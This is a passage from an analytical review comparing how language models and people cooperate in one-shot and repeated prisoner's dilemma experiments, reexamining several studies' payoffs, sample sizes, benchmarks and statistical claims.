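| o1 | 0% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% |

Four copies of each model played four matches per treatment in each of two sessions, so each model made 32 choices per treatment. With 32 choices, a rate near 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, even if every choice is independent. GPT-4o's change from 7 cooperative choices to 10 could easily be chance, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's change from 12 to all 32 is too large to be easily explained by chance.

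Zheng and colleagues interpret the overall rise in cooperation from 16 to 33 per cent as a sign that language models overreact to mentions of the future, since the dice treatment mentions possible further rounds but rules them out. The counts are consistent with this only for Anthropic's two Claude models, which went from 20 cooperative choices to 52. The other four models together went from 11 to 12.

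Carry-over from earlier games is another possible cause. Each session had three parts with different chances of another round, and in half of the dice sessions the one-round matches came last, after games in which cooperation could benefit a player. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in almost all of those longer games too. Zheng and colleagues ran the parts in both orders to control for such effects, but they combined the two orders when reporting each model's rates, so the effect of carry-over cannot be separated from that of the wording.

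Dal Bó's participants cooperated only 9 or 10 per cent of the time, whereas the Japanese students reached 45 per cent with the same K. Learning from results may explain part of the gap, because Dal Bó's participants saw what happened in each match before they met the next partner, and the Japanese students saw no results. Dal Bó's participants also played both one-round and longer matches in the same session. Moving between the two may have drawn their attention to the lack of later rounds in the one-round matches, just as seeing a range of stakes drew the Japanese students' attention to price.

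On average, the six models cooperated more often than people, whose rate was low, but the average describes none of the models well. Without the two Claude models, the combined rate was 8.6 per cent when the match lasted exactly one round and 9.4 per cent in the dice treatment, almost the same as the human rates. This similarity is coincidental, because it comes from averaging models with different rates. In one-round matches, GPT-4o cooperated about a quarter of the time, DeepSeek-V3 in 5 of 64 matches, o1 in 1 of 64 and DeepSeek-R1 in none.

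### Where the three studies agree and conflict

Results for the same model were fairly consistent across studies. GPT-3.5 cooperated in more than half of its games in both studies that used it, despite different prompts. DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated in either of its two studies, whether or not the instructions asked for an explanation. Among the other reasoning models from that period, only OpenAI's o1 had no recorded cooperation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Zheng and colleagues also ran with extended reasoning, cooperated in 28 of its 64 one-round matches, so reasoning before answering did not always lead to defection.

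The studies conflict on whether models cooperate more than people, and much of the conflict comes from differences between the three human benchmarks, which are 37 per cent, 45 per cent and about 10 per cent. GPT-4o's rate of 31 per cent in the dice treatment is about three times that of the people who played the same game, but lower than that of the Japanese students, who faced payoffs with the same K. GPT-3.5's rate is above all three benchmarks and DeepSeek-R1's is below all three, so the choice of benchmark changes only the size of the gap for these two models.

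The results for GPT-4 are less consistent. It cooperated at most 8 per cent of the time, less often than people did in every one of these experiments, but Polachek and colleagues point out that it was more generous than people in an earlier comparison, which used data from the MobLab teaching platform.

Teo argues that models and people differ in such games because people have limited powers of calculation and depart from the textbook solution in systematic ways. A language model trained on the textbooks should instead retrieve the solution to a famous game. The textbook solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, and GPT-4, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly did. GPT-4 stopped cooperating entirely when the instructions referred to strategies, as a textbook would. But the prisoner's dilemma is probably the most famous game of all, so the account does not explain why GPT-3.5 cooperated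 in about 80 per cent of first games, or why Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 44 of its 64 one-round matches.

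## Chatbots beside classroom players

GPT-4 almost never cooperated when Polachek and colleagues gave it the Japanese students' game. It cooperated far more often in an earlier study by Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, which reported cooperation rates of 91.67 per cent for GPT-4, 76.67 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 45.12 per cent for people. A follow-up with newer models from five companies found rates between 60 and 100 per cent and compared them with the same human figure. All these percentages describe the first round of a game with more rounds to come, so none is a one-shot rate.

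### Push or pull

The human data come from MobLab, where students, mostly in colleges and high schools, play economics games in class. The study's preprint, *A Turing Test* (2023), reports that the whole dataset covers 88,595 people in 59 countries between 2015 and 2023, with 57 per cent of the sessions in the United States. Those totals include several games, some of them about dividing money or taking risks.

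MobLab's prisoner's dilemma is a card game named Push and Pull. Burke, in *Tips for Game Theory Classes*, explains that each student either cooperates by pushing $400 to a partner or defects by pulling $300 to themselves. Two students who push get $400 each (R), and two who pull get $300 each (P). If only one pulls, that student gets both sums, $700 (T), and the other gets nothing (S). K is therefore (400 − 300)/(700 − 0), or about 0.14.

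That is lower than K in any of the human games tabulated earlier. Pushing always costs the player $300 and gives the partner only $400, so even a fairly generous person might decline. Mengel's regression predicts a cooperation rate of 19 per cent for these payoffs, and Charness and colleagues' Californian participants cooperated 23 per cent of the time when K was 0.17. The MobLab students' 45 per cent is high by comparison. Later rounds and the framing may account for some of the difference, since students see a choice between giving and taking instead of a table of payoffs.

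The chatbots played five rounds, but some of the students may have played a different number, because teachers can set the number of rounds. MobLab's analysis of its five-round games also does not fit the 45 per cent figure well. In the first round of those games, both players pushed in about 30 per cent of pairs, based on 9,004 observations. If 45 per cent of students push and partners choose independently, both should push in only about 20 per cent of pairs. To reach 30 per cent, about 55 per cent of students would have to push. Differences between classes could explain part of the discrepancy, because a cooperative class produces many cooperative pairs. But the 45 per cent may also include shorter games, in which students have less reason to cooperate. In that case, the fair human benchmark for a five-round game would be nearer 55 per cent, and the gap between GPT-4 and the students would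 shrink from 47 percentage points to about 37.

### The number of plays

Both rates match 60 plays for each chatbot: 55 out of 60 for GPT-4 and 46 out of 60 for GPT-3.5. The main text of the preprint implies 30 plays each, and the methods appendix gives 90 valid responses for this game, but neither figure fits GPT-4's rate of 91.67 per cent, which would be 27.5 plays out of 30 or 82.5 out of 90.

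The published standard errors point to the same number. Against a randomly chosen student, pulling earns a player $300 more than pushing, so the standard error of a chatbot's average earnings should be

300 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is its cooperation rate and n the number of plays. Mei and colleagues report $10.70 for GPT-4 and $16.38 for GPT-3.5, and both figures give an n of 60. The same calculation for the students gives about 80,000 choices.

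The appendix also describes 30 separate five-round sessions per chatbot, in which GPT-4 cooperated in the first round 29 times and GPT-3.5 21 times. Perhaps the 90 responses are these 30 plus the 60 behind the headline figures. If so, the combined rates would be 93 per cent for GPT-4 and 74 per cent for GPT-3.5, close to the headline figures.

With 60 plays, the 95 per cent margins are about 82 to 96 per cent for GPT-4 and 65 to 86 per cent for GPT-3.5. Chance cannot explain why either chatbot cooperated more than the students, even if the true student rate is 55 per cent. The margins don't cover other prompts or versions. Mei and colleagues used March 2023 snapshots of the two models, at a temperature of 1 and with OpenAI's standard instruction to be a helpful assistant.

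### After the first round

In later rounds the experimenters fixed the co-player's moves in advance. When the co-player defected in the first round, every GPT-4 session that had begun by cooperating switched to defection, as did most of the cooperative GPT-3.5 sessions and most of the cooperative students. Cooperating first and then answering defection with defection is how a player using tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, would begin.

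In the five-round sessions, the co-player defected again in the second round, but GPT-4 went back to cooperating in 25 of 30 sessions in the third, while GPT-3.5 cooperated in 14. The co-player then cooperated twice, and in the final round each chatbot cooperated in as many sessions as it had in the third.

GPT-4's 83 per cent cooperation rate in the final round is in some ways more informative than its 92 per cent rate in the first, because nobody can reward cooperation in a final round. MobLab found that fewer than 10 per cent of student pairs both cooperated in the fifth round. If GPT-4 was keeping track of how many rounds remained, it was not cooperating in order to be repaid. But a final round in which the other player has already cooperated twice still differs from a game between strangers.

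The chatbots' generosity reduced their earnings. Against a randomly chosen student, GPT-4 would earn $205 on average and the student $531, whereas two students would average $345 each. The pair's combined earnings would be slightly higher with GPT-4, at $737 instead of $690.

### A Turing test without a judge

In Alan Turing's original proposal, a person questions a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. Mei and colleagues used a calculation instead of a judge. They drew one action at random from the chatbot's plays and one from the students', looked up how common each action was among students, and counted the more common one as more human, with a tie if both were equally common. They concluded that, across all the games and a personality questionnaire, GPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from a random person.

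GPT-4 did badly against students in the prisoner's dilemma, where a pull beats a push and two identical actions tie. GPT-4 pulled 8.33 per cent of the time, while 54.88 per cent of students pulled. It therefore won in only 3.8 per cent of pairings (0.0833 × 0.4512), when it pulled and the student pushed, and lost in 50.3 per cent (0.9167 × 0.5488), when it pushed and the student pulled.

The table shows each player's results against a random student, rounded to whole percentages. The last three rows are calculated the same way, using the cooperation rates from the follow-up study.

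| Player | Cooperation rate | Wins | Ties | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 45% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77% | 11% | 47% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 4% | 46% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 18% | 49% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 3% | 46% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 | 100% | 0% | 45% | 55% |

A program that pulled every time would beat all of them, winning 45 per cent of draws and tying the rest. By this measure, it would be more human than an actual student. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes more generally that always choosing the most common human action maximises the score. The test measures how typical each single action is, but a population that always chose the typical action would not be much like a human one.

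The result also depends on whether more than half of the students pushed. If 55 per cent had, as MobLab's five-round data suggest, pushing would be the typical action, and GPT-4 would win 41 per cent of draws and lose 5 per cent with the same choices. The cooperation rates are a better guide to the size of the gap than the Turing test is.

### Do the chatbots weigh both players' payoffs equally?

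Mei and colleagues also tried to infer what the chatbots were aiming at. They assumed that a player maximises

*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

where *b* is 1 for a purely selfish player, 0 for a purely selfless one and 1/2 for a player who wants the largest total. For each value of *b*, they worked out how far each action fell short of the best available one against a random student, as a proportion, then squared the shortfalls and averaged them over all the games. The value with the smallest error was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for the students. Hence their conclusion that the chatbots act as if they give both players' payoffs equal weight.

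The prisoner's dilemma contributes very little to that estimate. Pushing costs the player $300 and gives the partner $400, so its advantage over pulling is 400(1 − *b*) − 300*b*, or 400 − 700*b*. It is positive when *b* is below 4/7, about 0.57, so a player who weighs the payoffs equally and one who cares only about the partner would both always push.

In three of the other games, the error at 0.5 is zero whatever the players do, so it is zero for the students as well as the chatbots. In the dictator game every division of $100 adds up to $100, so a player with *b* at 0.5 has no reason to prefer one division over another, even one that keeps everything. The same is true of the player who divides the proceeds in the trust game, where one person invests money with another and hopes to get some back. It is also true of the public goods game, because each dollar contributed costs the giver 50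 cents and brings any one partner 50 cents. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not account for how a total is shared, and they repeated the analysis with the square roots of the payoffs, which favours equal shares. The chatbots' best-fitting weights stayed close to 0.5. But under the first formula, 0.5 fits barely better than 0.6. To two decimal places, GPT-4's average error is 0.03 at both values and GPT-3.5's is 0.05 at both.

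They made a second estimate for each game separately, using a model in which players choose the better action more often but not always. For the prisoner's dilemma it gives a *b* of 0.572 for students, 0.570 for GPT-3.5 and 0.568 for GPT-4. Mei and colleagues describe the chatbots' weights as significantly lower, though cooperation rates of 45 and 92 per cent seem a lot to hang on a difference of 0.004. In this model the probability of cooperating is

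p = 1/(1 + e^−(400 − 700*b*))

and solving for *b* gives

*b* = (400 − ln(p/(1 − p)))/700

The logarithm is −0.2 for the students and 2.4 for GPT-4, both small beside 400, so every estimate is close to 4/7. If the payoffs were in hundreds of dollars, 400 and 700 would become 4 and 7, and the same choices would give weights of 0.60 for students, 0.40 for GPT-3.5 and 0.23 for GPT-4. The sizes of the weights therefore depend on the unit of money. The order of the three players does not, but it only reflects their cooperation rates.

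### Five companies' models in 2024

In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models available at the end of July 2024, using the same games and prompts. Their team, which overlaps with the first, reused the MobLab students as the human benchmark and collected 50 valid answers from each model for each game.

Among the five flagship models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 cooperated all 50 times. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated 94 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 60 per cent. Xie and colleagues call Gemini's rate significantly higher than the students' 45.12 per cent, which is true, but only narrowly. With 30 cooperative choices out of 50, the margin of error runs from about 46 to 72 per cent, so Gemini's rate would not differ clearly from a human benchmark of 55 per cent.

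The 12 older and smaller versions show that behavior differs with model size within a family. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was more conservative than the 70-billion version in the prisoner's dilemma and several other games. The smaller Llama 3 and Claude 3 models also gave more varied answers than the larger ones. A GPT-4 version from January 2024 gave less varied answers than earlier ones in every game except the one about risk. Across all the games, a GPT-3.5 snapshot from June 2023 came closest to the students' choices, probably because its own choices were relatively diverse.

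Xie and colleagues measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another, multiplied by how far it moves. With only two actions, this is the difference between the model's cooperation rate and the students', which was 15 percentage points for Gemini and 55 for the three models that always cooperated. This measure corrects the main fault of the Turing test, since a program that always defected would be 45 points away from the students.

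Lack of variety is not surprising in itself. Mei and colleagues compare a chatbot to one person set beside a whole population, and one person who always pushes would not be unusual. It becomes a problem when someone uses the chatbot to represent the population, and this problem has persisted in newer models. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to predict people's behaviour, partly with MobLab data. The general-purpose models still understated how much people differ, though here they were predicting other people's choices rather than making their own.

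Perfect cooperation in Push and Pull did not carry over to the public goods game. In that game, four players each have $20, and contributing $10 costs the giver $5 while giving the other three $15 between them. This is a far better bargain than in Push and Pull, where a player gives up $300 so that a partner gets $400, yet most of the flagship models contributed only about half their money. They often chose the middle in other games too, offering an even split in the dictator game and investing about $50 out of $100 in the trust game. Push and Pull has no middle option, so a model that leans only moderately towards generosity may push every time, and a rate of 100 per cent would overstate how cooperative it is.

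### One name, very different rates

Across the two studies, six models from four companies cooperated much more than classroom players in the first round of one game, Push and Pull, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cooperated somewhat more. Both studies use the same figure for the classroom players, 45.12 per cent, so the second does not independently confirm it, and any error in it would shift every model's gap in the same direction.

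The models' cooperation rates also vary widely between experiments. GPT-4 cooperated 92 per cent of the time in Push and Pull and at most 8 per cent in the Japanese game. GPT-4o reached 94 per cent in Push and Pull, but 22 and 31 per cent in the two one-round treatments of Zheng and colleagues. The payoffs cannot explain these gaps, because K was only 0.14 in Push and Pull, which should make cooperation rarer there than in the other two experiments, where K was 1/3. Versions of a model with the same name can differ, but probably not by this much in both cases. The later rounds and the wording are likelier causes, and the prompts also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had to give reasons. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single prompting tactic significantly changed the answers of four models in about half of a similar set of games.

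These data don't show how much of the 92 per cent is due to the prospect of later rounds and how much to the wording on the cards. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the same model snapshot play a single game with a stranger, first with the Push and Pull cards and then with neutral letters in place of those words. Until someone does that, the MobLab comparison is good evidence that these models tend to cooperate in the first round of a repeated game, but weak evidence about how they play a one-shot game.

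## Language models matched with human partners

When a language model plays a prisoner's dilemma with a person, researchers can measure both how often the model cooperates and how often the person cooperates with it. In the experiment closest to a true one-shot game, people cooperated less often with ChatGPT than with one another, even though ChatGPT cooperated every time. Such experiments are rare, and one of the best-known studies of models and "human opponents" did not use live opponents.

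### A partner who existed only in the prompt

In *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a one-shot sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each player earns 30 points if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 5. These payoffs give a K of 0.44.

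The prompt told the model that it would play once with another human, but no person received its choices. The human figures come from 96 people who played the same game with one another in an earlier experiment by Miettinen and colleagues (2020). The Next Web's *A prisoner's dilemma shows AI's path to human cooperation* (2023) nonetheless reported that GPT "played the game with a human".

Bauer and colleagues collected 200 replies from each model, at a temperature of 1. In each reply, the model gave its first move, its response to cooperation, its response to defection, and two predictions of what a human second mover would do. The 96 people had also made all three choices and stated their expectations.

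| Players | Cooperated as first mover | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 65% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 93% | 68.5% |
| People | 57% | 47% | 16% |

Someone who defects when both players choose simultaneously may be selfish, or may be willing to cooperate but afraid of being exploited. A second mover already knows the other player's choice, so this fear can't explain defection. If the other player cooperated, cooperating rather than defecting lowers the second mover's score by 20 points and raises the other player's by 25. After a defection, it lowers the second mover's score by 5 points and raises the other player's by 40.

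A player who simply cared about the other player's points would find it easier to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. People instead cooperated more often with cooperators, which suggests that they were returning good or bad treatment. GPT-4's cooperation rate also fell after defection, by 24.5 percentage points compared with 31 for people, but it still cooperated with most defectors. GPT-3.5 hardly responded to the first move. In 34 per cent of its replies it cooperated with a defector and defected on a cooperator, as would a player with a small, fixed concern for the other's points.

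The first move is weaker evidence of generosity. If *p* is the chance that the second mover returns cooperation and *q* the chance that the second mover cooperates after a defection, cooperating first earns 5 + 25*p* points on average and defecting first earns 10 + 40*q*. At the rates at which the 96 people responded, these averages are 16.8 and 16.4 points, so even a selfish first mover could reasonably have cooperated with them.

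GPT-4 predicted much more cooperative partners, with averages of 65 per cent for *p* and 59 per cent for *q*. If those predictions were right, it could expect 21 points from cooperating first and 34 from defecting first, so cooperating first meant giving up points. But the model wrote its predictions after making its choices, so the predictions may not have guided them.

Bauer and colleagues also argue that the models pursue a goal more rationally than people do. They fitted a formula in which players weight the other player's points differently depending on whether they are ahead or behind. It was consistent with 97 per cent of GPT-4's replies, 84.5 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 79 per cent of people's strategies. But the formula is so flexible that it also fitted 72.5 per cent of randomly generated strategies.

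The formula also fitted more of the people who cooperated first (96 per cent) than of those who defected (57 per cent). GPT-4 cooperated first 88 per cent of the time. If people had done the same, the formula would have fitted about 92 per cent of them. Most of the apparent gap in rationality therefore comes from the difference in how often people and GPT-4 cooperated first.

Both models behaved differently here than in the Japanese students' game. GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 80 per cent of first games there but in only 24 per cent of first moves here. Polachek and colleagues used the letter A for the generous choice, whereas here A meant defection, so a preference for A could explain part of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 mostly answered B when it moved second. GPT-4 cooperated more here, at 88 per cent compared with at most 8 per cent in the students' game.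 The prospect of repayment does not explain that increase, since GPT-4 was just as cooperative when it moved second and nobody could repay it.

### Real people, but ten rounds

In *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024) had live people play against a language model. They wrote software that lets a model take a participant's place in a laboratory experiment, and tried it on a sequential prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 28, 20, 8 and 0 cents (K = 0.43). Each pair played ten rounds together and knew the number in advance, so the models' cooperation rates are not one-shot rates.

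The study used three frames. The baseline prompt said only that the player was together with another participant. In the second frame, the two players had a joint enemy, whom they could deter by both cooperating. In the third, they were competing sellers in a market. For each model and frame, 200 pairs of copies played each other. In August 2023, GPT-4 also played 304 people at a laboratory in Cologne, moving first in every round.

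| Frame | GPT-3.5 with a copy | GPT-4 with a copy | People with people | People with GPT-4, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% | 59.4% |
| Joint enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 67.9% |
| Competition | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% | 55.9% |

The two columns for models average all ten rounds, while the figures for people playing with people come from one-shot games in an earlier experiment by Engel and Rand (2014). The models' first rounds are more comparable to those games. In the baseline frame, both models still cooperated more than people in the first round, GPT-3.5 between 80 and 90 per cent of the time and GPT-4 more than 90 per cent. In the competition frame, GPT-4's first-round rate was between 50 and 70 per cent, which is compatible with the human rate of 57 per cent, and its average was only 41 per cent because it cooperated less in later rounds.

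The effect of the competition frame is also hard to interpret. In the prompt, two cooperating sellers "successfully exploit customers" and share a monopoly profit, so a model that refused to cooperate might have been declining to fix prices rather than acting selfishly. The final question also differed. In the baseline and joint-enemy prompts, it was how many cents the player gives to the other, which suggests giving, but in the competition prompt it was which option the player chooses.

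People cooperated with GPT-4 less often than the earlier participants had cooperated with one another, by 15 percentage points in the baseline frame and 1 point in the competition frame. This is weak evidence that people are reluctant to cooperate with a machine, because the two experiments took place years apart and only the earlier one was one-shot. The people playing with GPT-4 also had a selfish reason to cooperate early, because it responded to defection by defecting. In the baseline frame, those who cooperated in the first round earned 169 cents in total, compared with 102 cents for those who defected.

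GPT-4 also cooperated at a different rate when its partner was a person rather than a copy of itself. A regression by Engel and colleagues implies that it cooperated with people in roughly 52 per cent of rounds in the baseline frame, 67 per cent in the joint-enemy frame and 54 per cent in the competition frame. They conclude that cooperation is lower when people take part, and GPT-4's rate almost halved in the baseline frame. In the competition frame, however, it seems to have cooperated more with people than with a copy of itself.

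### One game with money at stake

A fair test of how people treat a model must also measure how they treat a human partner in the same experiment. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test. In its main online experiment, 2,905 participants played five games without seeing results between games. One was a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 8, 5, 3 and 1, so K was 0.29.

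The January 2023 version of ChatGPT could decide in place of one of the two participants. Both participants still received the money, so defecting against ChatGPT took money from a real person. In the treatments where participants were told about ChatGPT's role, each made two choices, one to apply if a person decided for the other side and one to apply if ChatGPT did.

People cooperated 56 per cent of the time when a person made the other player's decision and 49 per cent when ChatGPT did. Each of the 1,936 participants chose in both situations, so the difference of 7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2 points. ChatGPT always cooperated, a rate 44 points above that of people playing people.

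The human rate of 56 per cent is also plausible, since it is almost the same as the average for the online workers who played a single game in Gächter and colleagues' study. ChatGPT's perfect score needs more caution. It was prompted to pretend to be a person and not to explain its answer, and we can infer little about other models from one early version of one chatbot.

A person received the money in both cases, so the gap cannot be explained by participants caring less about a machine's earnings. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than people, which was wrong for this game. They also said they cared less about equality when the AI made the other person's decision. The design may have exaggerated the gap, because participants made the two choices side by side, which draws attention to the difference between them. When participants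 did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, they behaved much as they did towards people.

Researchers use the term "machine penalty" for people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurrent finding, but it is not universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found that participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both.

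*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, by Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, describes a repeated public goods game with nearly 2,000 people. Letting players either reward or punish one another raised cooperation with supposed machines, but players still cooperated less with them than with humans. The gap disappeared when players could do both.

In games with feedback, differences in how machines and people play can distort the measured penalty. *When Trust Collides* (2025) avoids this by giving every participant language-model partners and changing only their descriptions, with one described as human. It had only 30 participants, and each played three games of 50 rounds, so it does not provide a one-shot rate either.

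### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's character changes how people treat it. In 2024 they recruited 1,152 students at five Chinese universities. Each student played ten rounds, with a new partner each round, and saw the result of each round before the next. The payoffs were 80, 70, 40 and 10 points, which give K = 0.43. The students earned real money.

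Some students played with other students, and the rest played with GPT-4. The model was given one of three descriptions of itself: a selfish agent that cared only about its own payoff, a cooperative agent that wanted to maximise both players' payoffs, or a fair agent that valued fairness but put its own interests somewhat ahead of its partner's. The main results concern the half of the students who knew whether their partners were people or machines.

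Before every choice, each player sent two messages to the other. The players usually agreed to cooperate, but nothing enforced the agreement, and defecting still earned 10 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperated and 30 more if the other player defected.

Wang and colleagues show the overall cooperation rates only in a graph. The 2024 preprint, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, reports the share of rounds in which players reached an agreement and the share of players who then broke it. The table uses these figures to give a range for each overall rate. The low end assumes that players without an agreement always defected, and the high end assumes that they always cooperated.

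| Students' partners | Students who broke an agreement | Partners who broke an agreement | Students' cooperation rate | Agents' cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other students | 45% | 45% | 41–66% | – |
| Fair agents | 57% | 10% | 38–50% | 79–92% |
| Cooperative agents | 68% | 0% | 26–45% | 81–100% |
| Selfish agents | 79% | 72% | 17–37% | 23–43% |

The cooperative agents cooperated close to 100 per cent of the time. They and the fair agents cooperated much more often than the students who played with them.

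Students cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents and with selfish agents than with other students. Their overall cooperation rate with fair agents did not differ significantly from the rate among students, and Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents overcome the machine penalty. The estimated difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the margin of error with 144 students in each group is roughly twice that, so a moderate penalty could remain.

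Students broke 57 per cent of their agreements with fair agents and 45 per cent of those with other students, a statistically significant difference. Fair agents made up for this by reaching agreements with students more often than other students did.

Players exchanged messages before the game, and most defections broke a promise. The cooperation rate therefore partly measures how far people feel bound by their word, unlike the rate in a silent one-shot game. It also depends on how persuasive the partner is, and the prompt told each agent to write a message that would convince the other player. The same students played rounds without messages, but the published results cover only the rounds with messages. The students might have cooperated at a very different rate with a GPT-4 that sent no messages.

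Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents did well because they behaved more like people, who are willing to cooperate but not unconditionally. Students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke agreements, which Wang and colleagues describe as a correlation. The fair agents also differed from the other two types in their aims and messages, so the result doesn't show that breaking agreements increases cooperation.

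The agents' own rates are poor evidence of how GPT-4 plays by default, because changing a short description in the prompt took it from cooperating in fewer than half of its rounds to cooperating in nearly all of them. Cooperation also varied by model in simulations without people, where fair agents based on GPT-4 generally cooperated more, and broke fewer promises, than those based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

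The other half of the students knew only that their partners might be people or machines. Their results had the same pattern, but the shortfall in cooperation was smaller, at 0.46 standard deviations rather than 0.97 with selfish agents and 0.19 rather than 0.52 with cooperative agents. They broke 54.5 per cent of their agreements with other students, compared with 45 per cent when students knew that their partners were human. The possibility that a partner was a machine may have made them less likely to keep agreements with people, although Dvorak and colleagues found no such effect in a game without messages.

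## Open-weight models beside people who change partners

The Chinese students who played with GPT-4 changed partners every round, but they exchanged messages before each choice. Researchers have also compared small open-weight models with two large sets of human data from games with changing partners and no messages. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can run exactly the same version again.

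The two comparisons seem to contradict each other. Most of the models cooperated far more than people in one, while one model followed human choices fairly closely in the other. The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference, because both comparisons included Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

### A hundred rounds in Brussels

The human cooperation rates of 56.1 per cent with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners come from *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022). At a laboratory in Brussels, 92 people played 100 rounds with the same partner, and 96 others played 100 rounds with a new, anonymous partner each time. Nobody knew how many rounds there would be. Everyone in the second group must have met at least one partner more than once, but because partners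 were anonymous, players couldn't recognise each other and reciprocate.

Gao and Raffo gave the same payoffs to five small models: Llama, Qwen, Google's Gemma 7B, Microsoft's Phi Mini MoE and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 7B. Each model played one 100-round run in each condition and answered with one letter, B for blue (cooperate) or Y for yellow (defect). In the fixed-partner condition, the prompt listed all the earlier moves. In the shuffled condition, Gao and Raffo told the model that its opponent would change and left out the history of play with that opponent. The opponent in this condition was a model without memory, apparently a second copy of the same model.

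| Players | Fixed partner | Changing partners | Co-players' rate with changing partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Falcon | over 87% | over 87% | 91–95% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% | 86% |
| Phi | 28% | 50% | 66% |

The last column follows from the points each player earned. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player gets 3 points whenever the co-player cooperates, plus 1 point whenever the player defects. Phi earned 248 points against changing partners and defected 50 times, so its co-player must have cooperated in (248 − 50)/3 = 66 rounds. The same formula reproduces the human averages of 212.2 and 157 points exactly.

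Llama also cooperated more than people when partners changed, and more than it did with a fixed partner. All five models therefore cooperated more than people in the shuffled condition, three of them by almost 60 percentage points or more. Yet the prompt told them to maximise their own points, and each cooperative choice earned one point less than defecting would have. Qwen earned 300 points by always cooperating, but could have earned 400 by always defecting, because its co-player cooperated every time and had no memory with which to retaliate.

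### Why the missing drop is more informative

The cooperative action was always labelled B and always listed first, so a model could have a high cooperation rate simply because it favoured B. Such a bias affects both conditions, so comparing a model's rates in the two conditions largely cancels it out.

The human level is also a questionable benchmark. Montero-Porras and colleagues showed each player the moves from the previous round even after the partner had changed, and 52 per cent of the players with changing partners said those moves had influenced them. Their average cooperation rate of 28.5 per cent therefore includes many choices made just after seeing a stranger defect. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, people who played once at the same K of 1/2 cooperated 51 per cent of the time. Phi's 50 per cent with changing partners is close to that rate, but Qwen, Falcon and Gemma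 still cooperate far more often.

The two groups of people played in the same laboratory with the same payoffs, so the drop in human cooperation mainly reflects whether the partner stays the same. Someone who used these models to study whether lasting relationships support cooperation would reach the wrong answer, even if the models' average was close to the human one. Phi, for example, cooperated 28 per cent of the time with a fixed partner, which is almost exactly the human rate with changing partners.

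Even so, the models in the shuffled condition lost the history as well as the lasting partner. In Phi's fixed-partner game, the co-player cooperated in only 35 rounds. Two copies that see each other's defections can respond by defecting more, and removing the history would then raise cooperation and hide any fall caused by changing partners. There is a hint of such a fall in the shuffled condition itself, where Phi cooperated in 50 rounds and its memoryless co-player in 66. Gao and Raffo also leave repeated runs to future work. Every round in a fixed-partner game depends on the earlier ones, so Phi's 28 per cent is closer to one observation than to a hundred independent ones.

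Zheng and colleagues' repetition of Dal Bó's experiment is a cleaner test because the treatments in the dice sessions differed mainly in the chance of another round with the same partner. When that chance went from three in four to zero, people's cooperation fell from 37.6 to 9.2 per cent, about as many percentage points as in Brussels. The six models' average fell only from 37.8 to 33.3 per cent.

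One model in that average may have behaved like people. Cooperation by the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 fell from 13.5 to 3.1 per cent, a drop of about three quarters, the same proportion as for people. But 3.1 per cent is a single cooperative choice out of 32, so the true fall could be much smaller. DeepSeek-R1, also open-weight, started with a cooperation rate too low to fall any further.

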